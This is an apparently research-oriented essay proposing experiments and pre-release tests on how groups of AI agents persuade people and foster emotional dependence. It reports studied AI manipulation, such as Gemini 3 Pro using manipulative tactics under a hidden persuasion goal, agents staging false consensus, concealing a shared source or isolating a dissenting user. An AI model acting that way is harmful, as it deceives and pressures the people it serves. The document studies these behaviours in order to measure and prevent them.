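They would also need more topics. Song's effect appeared on only one of two topics, and nobody can tell which result is the exception.

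### Separating the causes

Three agents might influence a person more than one agent does because the person pays more attention to each new speaker, treats the agents' agreement as evidence or feels outnumbered. An experiment with five conditions, all using the same arguments, could separate these causes. Earlier studies used some of these conditions, but combining all five is a new proposal. The results in the table are invented to show how the comparisons work.

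| Condition | What the person sees | Invented result (points moved) |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | The arguments as plain text, with no speaker | 5 |
| One agent | One agent presents all the arguments | 6 |
| Reported agreement | The same agent adds that two other agents reached the same view | 8 |
| Three agents, one model | Three agents share the arguments, and a prominent notice says that one model writes all their messages | 7 |
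| Three agents | The same three agents, without the notice | 9 |

The amplification here is 9 − 6 = 3 points. Reporting that other agents agree adds 2 points to one agent's effect, so most of the amplification would come from knowing about the agreement. The remaining point would come from having the other agents in the chat, where they can hold the person's attention or make him feel outnumbered.

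The notice that the agents share a model reduces the effect of three agents from 9 points to 7. Those 2 points would depend on people believing the agents are separate sources. Three agents with the notice still move people 1 point more than one agent does, and that difference would come from the number of voices, even though people know there is only one source. The notice might also lower trust by reminding people that they are talking with software, so the agents in the other conditions should carry an equally prominent notice that they are AI.

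The difference between one agent and text alone, 1 point here, measures what a speaker adds. Hu and Qu used a text-only control for language models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used a similar one for people. About a third of its 10,101 participants read cards with one-sided arguments, while the rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to promote one side. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements.

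A speaker did not always increase influence. In the discussions about supplements, people were less likely to strengthen an existing preference after chatting with the model than after reading the cards, unless the model had explicit instructions to manipulate them. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the supplement cards were presented as reviews from a focus group, which may have made them more persuasive. Text without a speaker should therefore not suggest that several people wrote it. The model could also add arguments that were not on the cards, so the study did not isolate the effect of having a speaker.

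Researchers could add a condition in which one agent listens alongside the participant and gradually becomes convinced. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* used an agent in this role, partly so that people wouldn't feel alienated by several persuaders. Researchers could also vary only how a panel looks, showing some participants the pooled predictions of several models and others the same predictions under separate names. *More Isn't Always Better* notes that earlier research on ensembles, which pool predictions in this way, treated the pool as one adviser.

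Song and colleagues used scripted arguments, but real agents respond to what a person says, which makes it harder to keep the content the same. One solution, also a new proposal, is to have a single program write every message in both conditions and have the chat window show the messages under one name for some participants and three names for others. The program would have to avoid phrases such as "I agree with Cody", which make sense only in a group. The conversations could still diverge if people respond differently to a group, but that would be a result of the number of agents.

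The five conditions allow ten pairwise comparisons, and some could show a large difference by chance. Researchers should name the main comparison before they collect data.

### Telling compliance from conversion

To tell compliance from conversion, researchers have to ask for a person's opinion more than once. Participants could state their view in the chat, where the agents can respond to it, and then again on a private form after the agents have gone. If only the answer in the chat has changed, the person has complied. If the private answer has also changed, the person was persuaded at least briefly, and if that change lasts a month, the person has converted.

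Stating a view publicly may make people stick to it, so half of the participants could skip the public answer. The follow-up should include people who talked with one agent, because lasting change is evidence of amplification only if several agents produce more of it than one does. Several agents might have a larger effect than one on the day of the conversation, but the difference might disappear within a month.

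Experiments can also measure people's actions. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether they would sign a petition, consult an adviser or give up part of a bonus payment for the option they had chosen. On public policy, the AI changed more opinions than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign, but it did not reliably affect donations. On supplements, it affected some stated preferences but neither of the actions. Measuring only opinions could therefore overstate what a group of agents can get people to do.

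When a question has a right answer, researchers should have the agents defend the truth in some conversations and a falsehood in others. Comparing the two would show whether a group of agents helps people tell good advice from bad or only makes them more obedient.

Participants should also rate how much pressure they felt, but only after giving their opinions, since the question might make them suspicious. Low ratings cannot prove that pressure was absent, because people may be reluctant to admit that a chatbot intimidated them. If felt pressure rises with the number of agents while private opinions stay the same, the group is probably producing discomfort or compliance rather than conversion.

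### Why net and absolute change can disagree

Net movement and absolute movement can lead to different conclusions from the same answers. In Lee and Lee's follow-up paper, unanimous opposition was associated with larger absolute changes of opinion, and a result that large would occur by chance only 1.2 percent of the time. For net movement, the figure was 5.2 percent, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for reporting an effect.

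Absolute movement also counts random variation in ratings, because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice. Suppose nobody's opinion changes, but each rating on a 100-point scale varies at random with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7.1 points, and its average size, ignoring direction, is about 0.8 times that, or 5.6 points. The agents would seem to have moved people by 5.6 points even if they had no influence. A control group that answers twice without persuasion in between would show how much of the absolute movement is noise.

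But net movement can hide reactance, so a study should report both measures and the share of people who moved in each direction.

Akbulut and colleagues instead account for direction by counting two groups separately: people who started on the side opposite the AI's and crossed the midpoint of 50, and people who already leaned towards the AI's side and became more extreme. This separates persuasion from reinforcement but discards much of the information. For example, a move from 49 to 51 counts as a conversion, but a move from 5 to 45 does not.

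### A trial of emotional dependence

Measuring emotional dependence takes weeks. The design below is a new proposal, but most of its questionnaires come from the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues.

One group of participants would get one companion, and another would get three companions in a shared chat. A third group would get no companions until the study ended, to show whether holidays or the season had changed people's loneliness. Fang and colleagues had no such group. All the companions should run on the same model, and people should have access to them for about two months.

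The companions should send the same amount of text in both conditions. Each time a participant writes, she might receive one message of 90 words or three of 30. But researchers should not equalise how long people spend chatting. If three companions keep people in the chat longer, that may be how the group creates dependence, and an analysis that adjusts for daily use, as Fang's main one did, would hide part of the effect.

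| What to measure | Questionnaire used by Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | The "craving" items of the Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9), reworded to refer to a chatbot |
| Excessive or compulsive use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) |
| Loneliness | Eight-item UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8) |
| Contact with family and friends | Six-item Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6) |

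Questions about "the chatbot" should be reworded for people with three AI companions. A user might hardly miss any one of them but feel lost without the group, so the questionnaire should ask about losing one companion and about losing all three. The questionnaire on social contact may be too coarse to pick up small changes, so participants could also keep a short daily log of hours spent with other people.

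Distress when access ends is part of the definition of emotional dependence, and researchers can measure it directly. They could randomly choose half of the participants in each companion group to lose access after six weeks and the rest after eight. Everyone would rate their mood daily. In the seventh week, researchers could compare the moods of people who had just lost their companions with those of people who still had them, and check whether the difference was larger for people with three companions. Participants should know from the start that access will end and should get several days' notice.

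Dropouts would be a serious problem. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people, but only 981 (39 percent) completed the study. At that rate, researchers would have to enrol about 450 people per group to end up with 175. They should also keep surveying people who stop chatting. Otherwise, if having three companions annoys many users into leaving, those who remain will be unusually fond of the companions, which will make the companions look more addictive than they are.

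The trial also needs rules for stopping. Fang and colleagues watched for extreme use, which they did not find, and gave participants information about mental health support. A trial that tries to detect dependence should go further:

- Contact any participant who mentions self-harm, and have a clinician decide whether they should continue.
- Set a limit on daily use in advance, and check on anyone who exceeds it for several days.
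- Check on anyone whose time with other people falls sharply.
- Let an independent board end a condition early if its participants are clearly doing worse than the others.

Cutting off access at once could cause someone who has become dependent the distress that the trial is studying. Researchers should be ready to reduce access gradually and offer other support. The companions must also let people leave without using guilt or teasing hints to keep them, unless the trial is about those tactics.

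### Testing the agents before release

A company can test how its agents behave before exposing anyone to them. Several recent benchmarks, or standard tests, do this for single agents, but none appears to test how several agents together treat one user.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) sent 368 prompts about emotional situations to four models and checked whether each reply encouraged companionship or maintained boundaries. All four models encouraged companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses longer conversations in Chinese and English and aims to distinguish real support from a warm tone. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, even though they were the most immersive.

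*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. It combines 26 benchmarks into 809 measures of whether a model does something helpful or avoids something harmful. Its 48,540 six-turn conversations each paired one of ten models with one simulated user. The models behaved helpfully in 68.7 percent of the tests for helpful behaviour and avoided harm in 53.1 percent of the tests for harm.

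Existing tests with several agents target other agents rather than people. *GroupGuard* (2026) studies agents that stage a false consensus or band together against everyone outside their group. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) gives one agent the hidden goal of getting another to abandon its research direction. Researchers could adapt ideas from both to test influence on a person.

One method from ImpactBench would be easy to adapt for a group of agents. The simulated user has a specific task at certain turns, such as objecting to the last reply or revealing something important, and improvises in between. A company could use the turns with specific tasks to check for three problems. The tests below are new proposals.

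A test of whether the agents pile on would have the simulated user disagree with them. A judge would count how many agents argue back before the user can reply, how many of those add a new reason, and how often they appeal to their own number ("we all think so"). The user should be right half of the time, so that the test can distinguish three agents defending a dangerous mistake from three agents correcting one.

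To test whether the agents hide a common source, the user would ask them whether they reached their views separately. The company knows the answer, so it can check their replies. If all three agents run on one model with one set of documents, an agent that claims to have "looked into it independently" fails, even if its advice is good. An agent should also fail if it makes such a claim without being asked.

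A test of whether the agents isolate a dissenting user would have her mention a friend who disagrees with them or say that she wants to discuss the matter with her family. The judge would look for attempts to discourage her or belittle the friend. It would also check whether the agents start talking to each other about the user instead of answering her, and how they treat an agent that takes her side.

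The company has to test the whole group, in the size it plans to release. Even if each agent rarely misbehaves, a group gives the user more chances to encounter bad behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro used at least one manipulative tactic in 8.8 percent of its replies about public policy when Akbulut and colleagues gave it a hidden goal but did not tell it to manipulate people. Suppose each agent in a group does the same, independently of the others. In a conversation of five rounds, a user with one agent would encounter such a tactic 37 percent of the time:

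1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ = 0.37

With three agents, there would be 15 replies, and the figure would rise to 75 percent. Agents that share a model may misbehave at the same moments, in which case fewer conversations would include misbehavior, but those that did would include more of it.

Counting the agents' manipulative tactics does not measure their influence. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to use such tactics, the share of replies using them rose from 8.8 to 30.3 percent, but the effect on people was often no larger. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less influence. A company could therefore reduce pile-ons without making its agents less persuasive, and only an experiment with people would show this.

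### What simulated users cannot replace

Experiments with simulated users cost little and don't expose people to bullying by agents. They are useful for finding out what agents do, but they are poor evidence of how people respond.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too alike, and they rarely showed realistic frustration. This is a particular problem for studying groups of agents, because frustrated people may resist or leave. Researchers who use overly cooperative simulated users could miss reactance entirely and conclude that five agents are always more persuasive than three.

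Simulated opinions also depend heavily on the set-up. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), models read other people's messages in a debate and revised their stance. Only some models revised it as people did, and only when researchers gave them realistic starting opinions.

Random assignment may not be enough to isolate the effect of the number of agents in an experiment on simulated users. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) warns that changing one detail for a simulated user can change other things about that user. For example, a model that reads "you are talking with five agents" might simulate a keen user of new technology, while one that reads "you are talking with an agent" might simulate someone more typical. The experiment would then compare different kinds of people as well as different numbers of agents. Real participants have the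 same personality whichever condition they are assigned to.

Language models also have their own tendencies to follow a group. They often adopt a repeated answer even when it isn't attributed to any speaker, and they follow other AI assistants more readily than they follow people. A simulated user that yields to three agents may be showing one of these tendencies.

Agents can also behave differently with simulated users than with real people. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in simulated dialogues than in real ones, probably because simulated users behave differently. A company that tests its agents only on simulated users could therefore misjudge the agents as well as the users.

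A simulator might still be useful if it predicted the amplification well in experiments with people, on several topics, before anyone knew the results. Until a simulator does this, it is best used to choose which conditions are worth testing on people.

### Deceiving participants

Many experiments on influence depend on some deception, because people who know exactly what a study measures may behave differently. Akbulut and colleagues invented charities, investment funds and supplements, and let participants believe their choices had real consequences. Afterwards, participants watched a video and read an explanation of the deception, then had to pass a quiz about it. An ethics committee within Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, oversaw the study.

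Participants in that study had at least agreed to take part in research, unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment. Researchers who study agents that pass as people could give participants the same general warning that Chen's players received, though the results would probably understate the effect on people who get no warning.

Researchers can avoid some lies. Before an agent reports that two other agents agree with it, researchers can ask two other agents and use the claim only if they do agree. To study how people react to agents that share a model, researchers can leave out the notice about the model without saying that the agents are independent. People may still assume that they are, so researchers should explain the shared model afterwards.

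A follow-up after a month makes it harder to decide when to debrief participants. If researchers reveal everything on the first day, they change the opinions they want to measure later, but if they wait, people may spend a month believing something false. Researchers can correct factual errors immediately and limit the follow-up to questions of opinion that have accurate arguments on both sides. They would then not learn how long people believe harmful falsehoods, such as bad medical advice. That would be useful to know, but researchers cannot justify leaving people with dangerous advice to find out.
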